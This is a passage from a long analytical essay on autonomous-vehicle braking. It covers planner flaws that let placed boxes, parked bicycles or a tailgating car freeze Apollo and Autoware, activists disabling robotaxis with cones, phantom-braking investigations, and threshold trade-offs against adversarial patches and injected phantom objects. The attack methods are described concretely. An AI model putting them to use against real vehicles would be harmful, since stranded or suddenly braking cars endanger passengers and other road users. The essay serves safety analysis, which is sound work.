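Autoware's buffer was three times as wide, at 1.2 metres, which made lanes up to 4.35 metres wide vulnerable. In a 2.7-metre lane, each object could be more than 80 cm outside the lane. When Wan and colleagues simulated the attack, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there about 30 minutes later. They read the code and confirmed that the car would never move off.

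The researchers also tested the arrangement with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ fitted with a lidar. They marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a trash can beside it, and recorded sensor data while a person drove along the lane. From this recording, Autoware's software detected both objects correctly in every frame, and its planner ordered a stop in every frame. Because a person was driving, the test did not show how the car would have braked. Apollo's narrower buffer would have left 2.7 metres in the same lane, enough for the car to pass.

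### Nine vulnerabilities in three planners

PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities across the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. Both Apollo versions had the same seven.

| Software | Situation | What the attacker adds | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Wide buffer around stationary objects |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car close behind | The car never changes lanes | Following car counts as occupying the new lane |
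| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Another vehicle or object in front of it | Permanent stop | Wrong judgement of whether the car needs to pass |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | A box off the road | Permanent stop | Probable bug |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop | Overcautious distance check |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | Overcautious collision check |
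| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | Bicycles count as waiting traffic |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | Wide buffer around stationary objects |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop | Wide buffer around their paths |

In the bicycle case, Apollo relied on distance instead of judging whether the bicycle was going to cross. At a four-way stop, Apollo lets traffic that arrived earlier go first and keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles it is waiting for. A bicycle could get onto this list if it was within 5 metres of the centre of a lane. For a lane 3.6 metres wide, that includes bicycles standing 3 metres outside it. If one of them is parked, the car waits forever at an empty intersection because the bicycle never crosses.

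The lane-change rule has a similar flaw. Apollo treats a nearby vehicle as occupying the new lane if any part of it is within 2.5 metres of that lane's centre. On a road with 3.5-metre lanes, a car 2.11 metres wide that is following the automated car in the middle of the same lane comes within 2.45 metres of the new lane's centre. An attacker can therefore prevent the automated car from ever changing lanes just by tailgating it.

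The group confirmed that the Apollo vulnerabilities were still present in version 6.0, then the latest. These systems were open source, and commercial robotaxis may use quite different planners. More recent testing suggests that Apollo's planner still made needless stops. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a car that stops near a stop sign and never sets off again. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it. After a failed lane change, the software planned a new route, cleared its planning history, and then could not handle the wall.

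In one collision in the same tests, Apollo's path optimisation, which favours a comfortable ride, prevented the car from braking at full strength. A planner can be too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough in another, so making it less cautious in every situation would not fix both problems.

### Why a smaller buffer is no simple repair

A software patch could fix the probable bug. Wan and colleagues consider the other eight vulnerabilities harder to fix, because developers may already have tuned the buffers for safety and smaller buffers might cause collisions.

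In the 2.7-metre lane, Apollo's buffer would have to shrink from 40 cm to about 29 cm for the car to get through. But the smaller buffer would also apply on every other road, including faster ones. PlanFuzz cannot show how much safety those 11 cm provide, because it gives the planner exact positions. On a real road, the buffer presumably also has to allow for errors in the measured position of the box and in the car's steering.

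The group suggests a margin that varies with speed, since a slower car needs less room. The car could then creep between the boxes and still keep its distance at higher speeds. Wan and colleagues leave the design to future work, because the right margin would also depend on vehicle size, road conditions and what else is moving nearby. A flexible margin would do little about the parked bicycles, because the car is already stationary and wrongly treats them as waiting to go.

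### Cones, eggs and a Toyota Corolla

Some evidence suggests that commercial robotaxis have had the same weakness. Wan and colleagues describe a passenger's video of a Waymo robotaxi held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner, though Waymo published no explanation. The car contacted remote staff twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come.

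In 2023, a San Francisco activist group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the hoods of empty cars. The group opposed the expansion of the services run by Waymo and Cruise. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, it did this dozens of times over a few months. A car would flash its lights and stay where it was until someone removed the cone. The method needed little skill, and the group taught it to the public in a TikTok video, Fortune (2023) reported. A Mission Local reporter watched activists stop one car from each company within 45 minutes. In the activists' experience, a crew could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes.

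These protests are weaker evidence of an overcautious planner than the boxes are. Neither company told KQED why a cone disabled its cars, and a cone on the hood may block a sensor's view. An empty car has no driver to get out and remove it.

A more recent campaign began in Denver in September 2026, when Waymo launched its service there. Police believe one man has since thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times, according to Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the man stops a car by pulling his Toyota Corolla in front of it, then blocks it in with cones, which Waymo's software treats as marking areas the car must not enter. The Corolla would have stopped a human driver too, but a person could get out and move the cones, or push past them.

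The district attorney's office said it did not believe the man had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage, but officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him. Waymo put its costs at about $2,000 and had to take cars out of service. Wan and colleagues had suggested that a business rival might have a motive for such attacks. Police traced the Corolla to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, but the man's motive is unknown.

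A stop can also leave a passenger exposed to attack. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 and shattered its windshield while a passenger sat inside. For about ten minutes, the passenger could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Barmann does not say why the car had stopped, so the vandals may have exploited its caution or may have found it already stopped.

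Cones do not always stop a Waymo, however. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that in November 2026, while the California Highway Patrol was holding back freeway traffic to clear debris, a Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and gave up only after officers closed it. If Waymo responded to the pranks by making its cars less cautious around cones, it would risk more incidents like these, and there may be road workers behind the cones.

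### A game of chicken at the crosswalk

Even people with no wish to harm robotaxis might take advantage of their caution. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way, but a collision would be far worse for the pedestrian. Pedestrians therefore often wait even when they have the right of way, in case the driver is drunk or distracted, but they have no such reason to wait for a car that always yields.

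A simple calculation shows how certain the pedestrian has to be. Let q be the probability that the car fails to yield, b the benefit of crossing without waiting, and h the harm of a collision. Stepping out is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × b > q × h,

which gives

q < b / (b + h).

The rule for when a pedestrian should step out has the same form as the rule for when a car should brake. If a collision is a million times as bad as waiting, the pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car won't yield is below about one in a million.

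The pedestrian also has to know which cars are automated, as Millard-Ball points out in The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. Suppose that one human driver in 1,000 fails to yield, that automated cars always yield, and that pedestrians cannot tell them apart. Even if 90% of cars were automated, the chance that a random car would fail to yield would be one in 10,000, still 100 times too high. The advantage therefore depends on recognising the automated cars or on having almost no human drivers left. According to a 2016 Guardian headline cited by Wan and colleagues, Volvo's first self-driving cars would be unmarked so that other drivers would not try to bully them.

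A pedestrian who recognises an automated car can make it stop only if it has room to brake. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, limits the argument to places where visibility and speed leave enough braking distance. Feifel and colleagues estimate that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 22 metres to stop, so someone who steps out 10 metres ahead of it cannot count on it stopping in time, even if its planner is cautious.

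Where these conditions hold, Millard-Ball expects automated cars to be at a disadvantage in dense cities, which may slow their adoption. He said in HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* that the model is "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes are possible.

Events so far only partly support the argument. Wan and colleagues cite a report that Waymo cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because human drivers took advantage of their timid driving. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco stopped in traffic lanes and blocked key streets as crowds gathered for the fireworks. In a letter that Barmann quotes, the mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with growing numbers of both vehicles and pedestrians. This resembles the gridlock that Millard-Ball describes, but the mayor did not suggest that pedestrians were exploiting the cars.

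Pedestrians have not brought Waymo's service to a halt in ordinary traffic. Stumpf reports that its cars cover about 4 million miles a week. But they still share the streets with many human drivers, so Millard-Ball's scenario of a city dominated by automated cars remains untested.

The people who have deliberately stopped robotaxis also had a different goal from a pedestrian playing chicken, who wants to cross the road and delays the car by only a few seconds. Protesters want to stop the car, so they have no reason to let it go, and someone who leaves a cone in the road does not have to stand in front of the car. Millard-Ball's possible countermeasures, such as roadside fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, might deter impatient pedestrians but would do little about cones or boxes.

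The game also leaves out the driver behind. In August 2026, a human driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). In *Demo*, a one-page companion to their main paper, Wan, Shen and colleagues simulated a similar crash on a highway off-ramp, where the car in front braked sharply for two objects that were not on the road.

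## How does the harm of a false stop compare with that of a missed pedestrian?

A rule for balancing false stops against missed pedestrians needs a ratio between their harms. There is plenty of evidence on false stops because drivers complain when their cars brake for no reason.

### 695,000 Teslas and no known crash

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating what owners called "phantom braking" in the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. It had received 354 complaints in the previous nine months, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Owners reported that their cars braked without warning at highway speed, often several times on one drive.

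NHTSA closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 cars, on 29 June 2026. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 1,182 complaints to the agency. Adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900, or roughly one for every 27 cars. NHTSA identified no collision, injury or death among them.

In a typical case, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead to explain it. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. The investigation covered adaptive cruise control and the Tesla systems that also steer, but not AEB. Its clean record therefore applies to fairly mild braking that a driver could cancel.

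The gap behind the car helps explain that record. A car that loses 20 mph at a steady rate over three seconds ends up 13 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 metres. If that driver did nothing during those three seconds, more than half of the gap would remain, although the cars would keep closing at 20 mph until one of the drivers reacted.

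Some of Tesla's data aligned with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch could plausibly have caused false braking, since a camera-only car has no radar to help it tell a shadow from an object, but NHTSA reports only that the two aligned. Tesla released software updates to address false braking in February and March 2022. Complaints later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may have helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake falsely. They had clustered around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage, so some of the decline may be due to fading publicity.

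NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### False stops that ended in crashes

AEB brakes harder than cruise control, and its false activations have a worse record. In 2024, NHTSA widened an investigation of Honda's version, the Collision Mitigation Braking System, in CR-V and Accord cars, which covers over 3 million vehicles according to CBT News. Of 1,294 complaints to the agency, 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury. Reports from other sources raised the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. At least 46 of the injury incidents therefore had no crash on record, presumably because the braking itself hurt somebody in the car, which can happen even with no vehicle behind.

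A separate investigation covers about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three alleging a crash. Honda told the agency that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many customers complained that dealers had called the braking normal.

Honda also won a jury verdict in an eight-year class action over the CR-V and Accord, according to Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. Honda argued in court that an imperfect system is not necessarily legally defective, Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports. But in its *Product Update* (2026), a July bulletin to dealers, Honda attributes "unexpected vehicle deceleration" in many of the same cars to software programming issues and tells dealers to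 install new software, which it classed as a product update.

Heavy trucks have the worst record. In 2023, drivers of Daimler's Freightliner Cascadia trucks told NHTSA about false AEB activations that ranged from a brief touch of the brakes to a full stop in the travel lane. By the time NHTSA upgraded its investigation, it had 347 reports, including 24 crashes, 13 incidents with injuries and one with a death. The investigation was still active in April 2026, when NHTSA sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

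Driverless-car companies have recalled software for the same reason. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers 7,632 times that Cruise vehicles braked hard. The agency determined that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) traces the braking to vehicles or cyclists that came up quickly from behind. The software could mispredict where they were going, or the car's sensors could become less precise at short range, and the car then braked in front of them. This false positive is especially harmful because the system brakes hardest when someone is close enough to hit the car. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

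Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software in 258 vehicles in 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. In a chronology for the recall, Zoox describes two of them, both in April 2024. In Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a Zoox car wrongly predicted a collision and braked in front of a motorcycle riding between lanes. Zoox argued that such situations were rare and the harm was slight.

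| Vehicles | What the total counts | Total | Crashes | Crashes as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Vehicles with reports, mostly from Tesla's records | 25,900 | 0 | 0% |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Reports of false AEB | 475 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Complaints to NHTSA about false AEB | 1,294 | 31 | 2.4% |
| Daimler trucks | Reports of false AEB | 347 | 24 | 6.9% |
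| Cruise | All hard braking, needed or not | 7,632 | 10 | 0.13% |

The shares for Honda and Daimler probably overstate the risk of a false stop, because a driver who has crashed is more likely to file a report than one who was only startled. Cruise's figure is more useful because its vehicles recorded their hard braking whether or not a crash followed, but the total includes an unknown number of necessary stops.

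Standing still appears to be less dangerous than stopping suddenly. NHTSA also reviewed incidents in which Cruise vehicles became immobilised, and found that none had led to a crash or injury.

### What the one-second delay did in Tempe

Uber had reason to worry about sudden stops before the fatal crash in Tempe. NTSB reports that between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. NTSB does not say how many of those rear-end crashes followed needless braking.

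Uber's one-second delay, called action suppression, began 1.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman. Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was then about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. These figures can be used to estimate the delay's effect on the crash.

| From 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, with braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed | 35 mph |
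| No delay, with full braking after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold | 14 mph |

Removing the delay alone would have reduced the speed by only about 4 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The system needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, more than it had left. Slowing even to 35 mph would have required another change, because the software would not brake hard unless it could avoid the crash altogether. Under its actual rules, removing the delay would have started the alarm and a gentle slowdown one second earlier.

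Full braking would have made a much larger difference. A slower car would also have given the woman, who kept walking, more time to get out of its way, and the 14 mph figure does not include this effect. Together, the delay and the braking limits removed the last chance to make the crash far less violent, and perhaps to avoid it.

Neither explains why the software took so long to recognise that she was in the SUV's path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. With that much time, the car would not have needed an emergency stop.

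The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in an experimental system that often raises false alarms. It objected to combining this delay with software that would not brake when braking could only soften a crash, and to Uber's reliance on a single human operator. Uber later phased out the delay, allowed the software to brake in unavoidable crashes and kept Volvo's AEB switched on. A test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, supports the last change. It recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

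The operator was supposed to make the delay safe. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond. The operator had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving. People are bad at monitoring automation, and they get worse at noticing its failures as those failures become rarer.

### Both errors in one simulation

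The field cases involve different vehicles and records, but Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested both errors on the same simulated car in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (December 2025). The car had a lidar, a neural-network detector, a simple tracker and two controllers. The AEB controller braked when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and the cruise controller kept at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

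The researchers did not simulate lasers or mirrors. They altered the list of detected objects that the controllers received, by deleting a real vehicle, adding a phantom, changing the distances or making detections flicker. They used six situations:

- following a vehicle on a highway
- stop-and-go traffic
- a vehicle cutting in
- a parked vehicle partly blocking the lane
- a curved road
- several vehicles interacting

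The researchers first ran each situation 120 times with no errors added, for 720 runs in all. The car made an emergency stop in 6.1% of them, always for a real hazard. The researchers then repeated the runs with errors added, and again with safeguards switched on.

On the highway, briefly deleting the vehicle ahead led to crashes in 27.3% of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, crashes were less frequent, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without errors.

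Phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The danger in a false stop is being hit from behind. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds just after the false braking, but the paper does not report how many rear-end crashes occurred. Without that number, there is nothing to compare with the 27.3% for missed vehicles, so the experiment cannot show how much worse a missed vehicle is than a false stop.

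An attacker can cause more than one type of error. When detections alternated from frame to frame, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs.

Ganiuly and colleagues tried three safeguards that change only the controllers, and leave the detector as it is.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Wait for an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
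| Limit how fast the braking force can change | Average jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, down 41.2%; no more oscillating in 78.5% of affected runs |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Highway crashes after a vehicle vanished down from 27.3% to 9.4%; travel time up 6.8% |
| All three together | 68.9% fewer collisions overall; 54.1% fewer false emergency stops |

The most encouraging result is that combining the safeguards reduced both errors, which no change of threshold can do. But the combination prevented fewer false stops than the three-frame rule alone, so the safeguards may partly counteract each other. The paper does not report how often the three-frame rule alone delayed braking for a real hazard. Most of the phantoms were very brief, which favors a rule that waits before braking, and an attacker could keep a phantom in place for longer.

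The percentages also depend on how long and how often the researchers made objects appear and vanish, so they are not estimates of what happens on real roads. The controllers were deliberately simple, with no camera to check the lidar, no planner to slow the car early and no human driver. Two of the results are inconsistent, because the paper reports peak braking of no more than 6.0 m/s² in the error-free runs but also reports that 4.8% of one error-free group exceeded 6.5 m/s². The missing object was another vehicle, and the simulation did not include a pedestrian, who would be a smaller target for the lidar and suffer far more in a collision.

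### Speed, following distance and a driver who can override

How dangerous a false stop is depends largely on the vehicle behind. Suppose that two vehicles are travelling at speed v, with the second following h seconds behind. The first brakes to a standstill at a deceleration of a. The driver behind takes r seconds to react and then brakes at b. While stopping, the first vehicle covers v²/2a and the second covers v × r + v²/2b. The second begins v × h behind, so it avoids a collision if

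v × h + v²/2a > v × r + v²/2b.

Dividing by v gives the time gap it needs:

h > r + (v/2) × (1/b − 1/a).

If both vehicles brake equally hard, the last term disappears, and a driver whose time gap is longer than their reaction time is safe at any speed. If the second vehicle has weaker brakes, or its driver hesitates to brake fully, the time gap it needs grows with speed. The table assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, with the first vehicle braking at 7 m/s² and the second at 5 m/s².

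| Speed | Time gap needed | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.7 seconds | 14 metres |
| 60 km/h | 2.0 seconds | 33 metres |
| 110 km/h | 2.4 seconds | 73 metres |

At 60 km/h, a driver who keeps a two-second gap stops with less than half a metre to spare. At 110 km/h, the same driver hits the stationary car ahead at about 38 km/h.

Higher speed makes a missed pedestrian worse too, because impact energy rises with the square of the speed. On a slow city street, however, car occupants usually survive a rear-end crash with little or no injury, while a pedestrian has no protection. The ratio of harm from a missed pedestrian to harm from a false stop is therefore probably highest on slow city streets and lower on fast roads with close traffic. A motorcycle behind the car lowers the ratio even in town, because its rider is as exposed as a pedestrian.

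A driver's ability to override the system reduces the harm of a false stop much more than that of a missed pedestrian. The driver feels a false stop at once and can press the accelerator, as the Tesla drivers did. When the system misses a pedestrian, no braking alerts the driver, who must already be watching the road to intervene. Driver supervision therefore raises the ratio of missed-pedestrian harm to false-stop harm, which favours more cautious braking.

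A driver can override a false stop only if the braking is mild enough or lasts long enough for the driver to respond. Safety drivers were on board both Zoox cars that motorcycles hit in April 2024, and also the cars in the three crashes that prompted the investigation of Cruise. With nobody at the wheel to override it, a mistaken stop may last until the software releases the brakes or remote staff step in.

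### A rough price for each error

Counting injuries allows a crude comparison. Cruise's record contains four injuries in 7,632 hard-braking events, or one in about 1,900. If every missed pedestrian were injured, a miss would be about 1,900 times as harmful as a hard stop. Under the expected-cost rule, the car should then brake for anything with more than a 0.05% chance of being a real pedestrian in its path.

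This figure could easily be several times too high or too low. With only four injuries, chance alone would allow a true rate between about one in 750 and one in 7,000. Not every missed pedestrian gets hurt, because some step back and some drivers brake in time. If only one in ten were injured, the ratio would fall to 190. But the calculation also treats all injuries as equal, and being hit by a car at speed is likely to be worse than most rear-end crashes.

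The mild braking in the Tesla cases suggests a much higher ratio. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, statisticians put its highest plausible rate at about 3/n. For 25,900 vehicles with one false braking each, that is at most one crash in about 8,600 false brakings. Some cars braked falsely many times, so the risk per event may be lower. Even if each crash were as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the ratio would be at least 8,600. This assumes that NHTSA or Tesla would have heard of any crash, which is not certain if the driver behind took the blame.

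The same car can therefore need different ratios for a gentle slowdown and an emergency stop. Both estimates also average over the roads and traffic where accidental false stops occurred.

### Why accident records understate the cost of an attack

An attacker can wait until a truck is close behind the car before triggering a false stop, whereas shadows and steel plates cause false stops regardless of the traffic behind. Suppose that only one hard stop in 100 occurs with someone following dangerously close, and that all the injuries come from those stops. An average of one injury per 1,900 stops would then mean one injury per 19 stops with a close follower. Each false stop by an attacker who waits for that situation would be 100 times as harmful as the recorded average, and the ratio would fall from 1,900 to 19.

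The attacker can also choose a fast road, or a place just beyond a bend where drivers have little time to see a stopped car. In the Cruise investigation, NHTSA found that the risk from an immobilised vehicle depended heavily on where it was and whether others could see it. The absence of crashes among those vehicles reflects where they happened to stop.

Past records also don't show how many cars one attack can affect. Accidental errors are scattered across many roads and years, but cars with the same software may all react to the same picture. The road in Tempe carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day in 2018. If 5% of them ran software that braked hard for a particular roadside image, a single screen showing that image could cause 840 false stops a day. At Cruise's average of one injury per 1,900 hard stops, that would injure someone every two or three days, even if the attacker did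 not choose dangerous moments.

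## Which braking threshold is best when an attacker picks the error?

Raising the braking threshold makes it harder to stop a car with a phantom object but easier to hide a real pedestrian from it. An engineer can weigh accidental errors by how often each one occurs, but an attacker can study the finished car and cause whichever error does more harm. The best threshold against an attacker therefore depends on how much the difficulty of each attack changes with the threshold.

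### Measured attack success

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, measured hiding attacks at several thresholds. They designed a patterned patch for each of six object detectors and added it digitally to the middle of the person in each of 331 photographs. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer put a box on the person. Any patch would hide some people from the detector, so they counted only those it still found behind a plain grey one.

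| Detector | Success at a threshold of 0.1 | Success at the usual threshold | Success at the highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% | 78.3% (0.5) | 83.8% (0.7) |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% | 65.3% (0.5) | 67.9% (0.7) |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% | 61.9% (0.5) | 68.6% (0.7) |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% | 18.2% (0.3) | 23.1% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% | 63.6% (0.3) | 81.2% (0.4) |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% | 54.9% (0.3) | 77.4% (0.4) |

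Hiding a person gets easier as the threshold rises for every detector, because the patch lowers the person's score and a higher threshold means that a smaller drop is enough. The size of the effect differs a lot between detectors. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1 almost defeats the patch against GDINO-Tiny, because most people wearing it still score above 0.1. YOLO11s still misses two thirds of them at 0.1, so a cautious threshold gives it little protection.

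These results are for a very strong attacker. The researchers had full access to each detector and never printed or photographed a patch. Their measure also leaves out the extra false detections from a low threshold. The thresholds in the table determine which boxes the detector reports. A car may apply a separate threshold for braking, but a camera-only car cannot brake for someone its detector never reports.

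Some newer models have no such threshold because they give no confidence score. Liang and colleagues also tested five of these, all vision-language models that answer a written request with the coordinates of a box. In the main test, whenever the patch worked on two of the five, they put the box in the wrong place rather than returning none. Later software may be unable to tell a misplaced box from a correct detection.

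No published study appears to measure injection attacks across a range of thresholds in the same way. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar detectors, comes close because it tests both injection and removal of objects and analyses the phantoms' confidence scores. But it counts an injection as successful if any predicted box overlaps the phantom closely enough, so it gives a single success rate rather than a rate for each threshold.

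The scores of individual phantoms give some idea of the curve's shape. A threshold slightly above 0.5 would filter out many of Khan and Hasan's pedestrian phantoms, but at close range even a threshold of 0.8 would not have filtered out Shuvo and Hossain's road picture. Shuvo and Hossain suggest that one detector, RetinaNet, was relatively resistant because it is less accurate. A detector that misses more real objects may also miss more phantoms.

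An attacker can also adapt to a higher threshold. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes pictures that a detector classifies as a road sign, although only 21% of people surveyed did. The program that generates them uses the detector's threshold as its target score, so if a manufacturer raises the threshold, the attacker can aim for a higher score. In tests on two production cars, printed fake speed-limit and children-crossing signs succeeded in 97% of runs. A curve measured with a fixed set of phantoms therefore probably understates how well injection works at high thresholds.

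### The threshold at which both attacks do equal harm

Let t be the threshold, I(t) the probability that an injection attack succeeds and H(t) the probability that a hiding attack succeeds. As t rises, I(t) falls and H(t) rises. Let C_I be the harm from a successful injection and C_H the harm from a successful hiding attack. An attacker who wants to do the most harm compares C_I × I(t) with C_H × H(t) and chooses the attack with the larger value. The defender should therefore choose the t that makes the larger value as small as possible:

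minimise max(C_I × I(t), C_H × H(t)).

The best braking threshold against an attacker minimizes the harm from whichever attack is worse, which game theorists call the minimax choice. Raising the threshold reduces the harm from injecting phantom objects but increases the harm from hiding real ones. If the two harm curves cross, the best threshold is where they do, because a lower threshold would make injection more harmful and a higher one would make hiding more harmful.

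In the following invented example, a successful hiding attack is 10 times as harmful as a successful injection, so C_H = 10 and C_I = 1.

| Threshold | I(t) | H(t) | Harm from injection | Harm from hiding | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.3, where both attacks do equal harm. A designer who expected the two attacks to be equally common would average their harms, getting 0.7 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.8 at 0.3 and 1.05 at 0.5, and so would choose 0.2. An attacker who noticed would then use only phantoms and do 0.9 units of harm per attempt.

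The best threshold depends on the curves, which change with the surroundings. When Liang and colleagues moved their patches to street photographs taken from Waymo vehicles, the success rate against YOLO26s fell from 65.3% to 38.7%, but the rate against RT-DETRv2 rose from 61.9% to 80.4%. If every H(t) in the example doubled on a real street, hiding would do 1.6 units of harm at a threshold of 0.3, and the best threshold would become 0.2, with a worst-case harm of 1.0.

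The case for a high threshold is also weaker if raising the threshold does less to stop phantoms. If the attacker adapts so that phantoms succeed 90% of the time at all three thresholds, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 gives no extra protection against them and still makes it easier to hide real objects.

### When one attack is worse at every threshold

The harm curves may not cross. If C_H is 100 in the example, hiding causes 5 units of harm at a threshold of 0.2, 8 at 0.3 and 15 at 0.5, while injection never causes more than 0.9. The defender should then choose the lowest threshold and accept the phantoms, because raising it to reduce phantom braking would increase the larger harm from hiding.

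The patch measurements suggest that this could happen in practice. An injection attack does at most C_I of harm, even if it always succeeds, so hiding is worse wherever H(t) is greater than C_I / C_H. Cruise's record gives a rough estimate that a missed pedestrian is 1,900 times as harmful as a hard stop, in which case that ratio would be about 0.05%. Every success rate in the table of patches is at least 70 times higher.

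If the attacker waits until another vehicle is dangerously close behind, the ratio falls to 19 and the limit rises to 5.3%. The patches hide a smaller share of people than this only from the two GDINO detectors, and only at a threshold of 0.1. At 0.2, they hide 29.3% of people from GDINO-Tiny and 22.5% from GDINO-Base. Against an attacker with such patches, none of the six detectors should use a threshold of 0.2 or more, even when false stops are unusually dangerous.

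Less reliable hiding attacks would change this. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack never worked. If a hiding attack against pedestrians succeeded only 1% of the time, its expected harm at a ratio of 19 would be 0.19, and a reliable phantom would do more harm.

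The same tests also show how injection can become the worse attack at every threshold. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had seen for one second, even a minute after it disappeared, and forgot it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the car might register it. To inject one, a single success is enough. If each of m opportunities goes the attacker's way with probability x, independently of the others, then

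hiding succeeds with probability x^m,

and

injection succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m.

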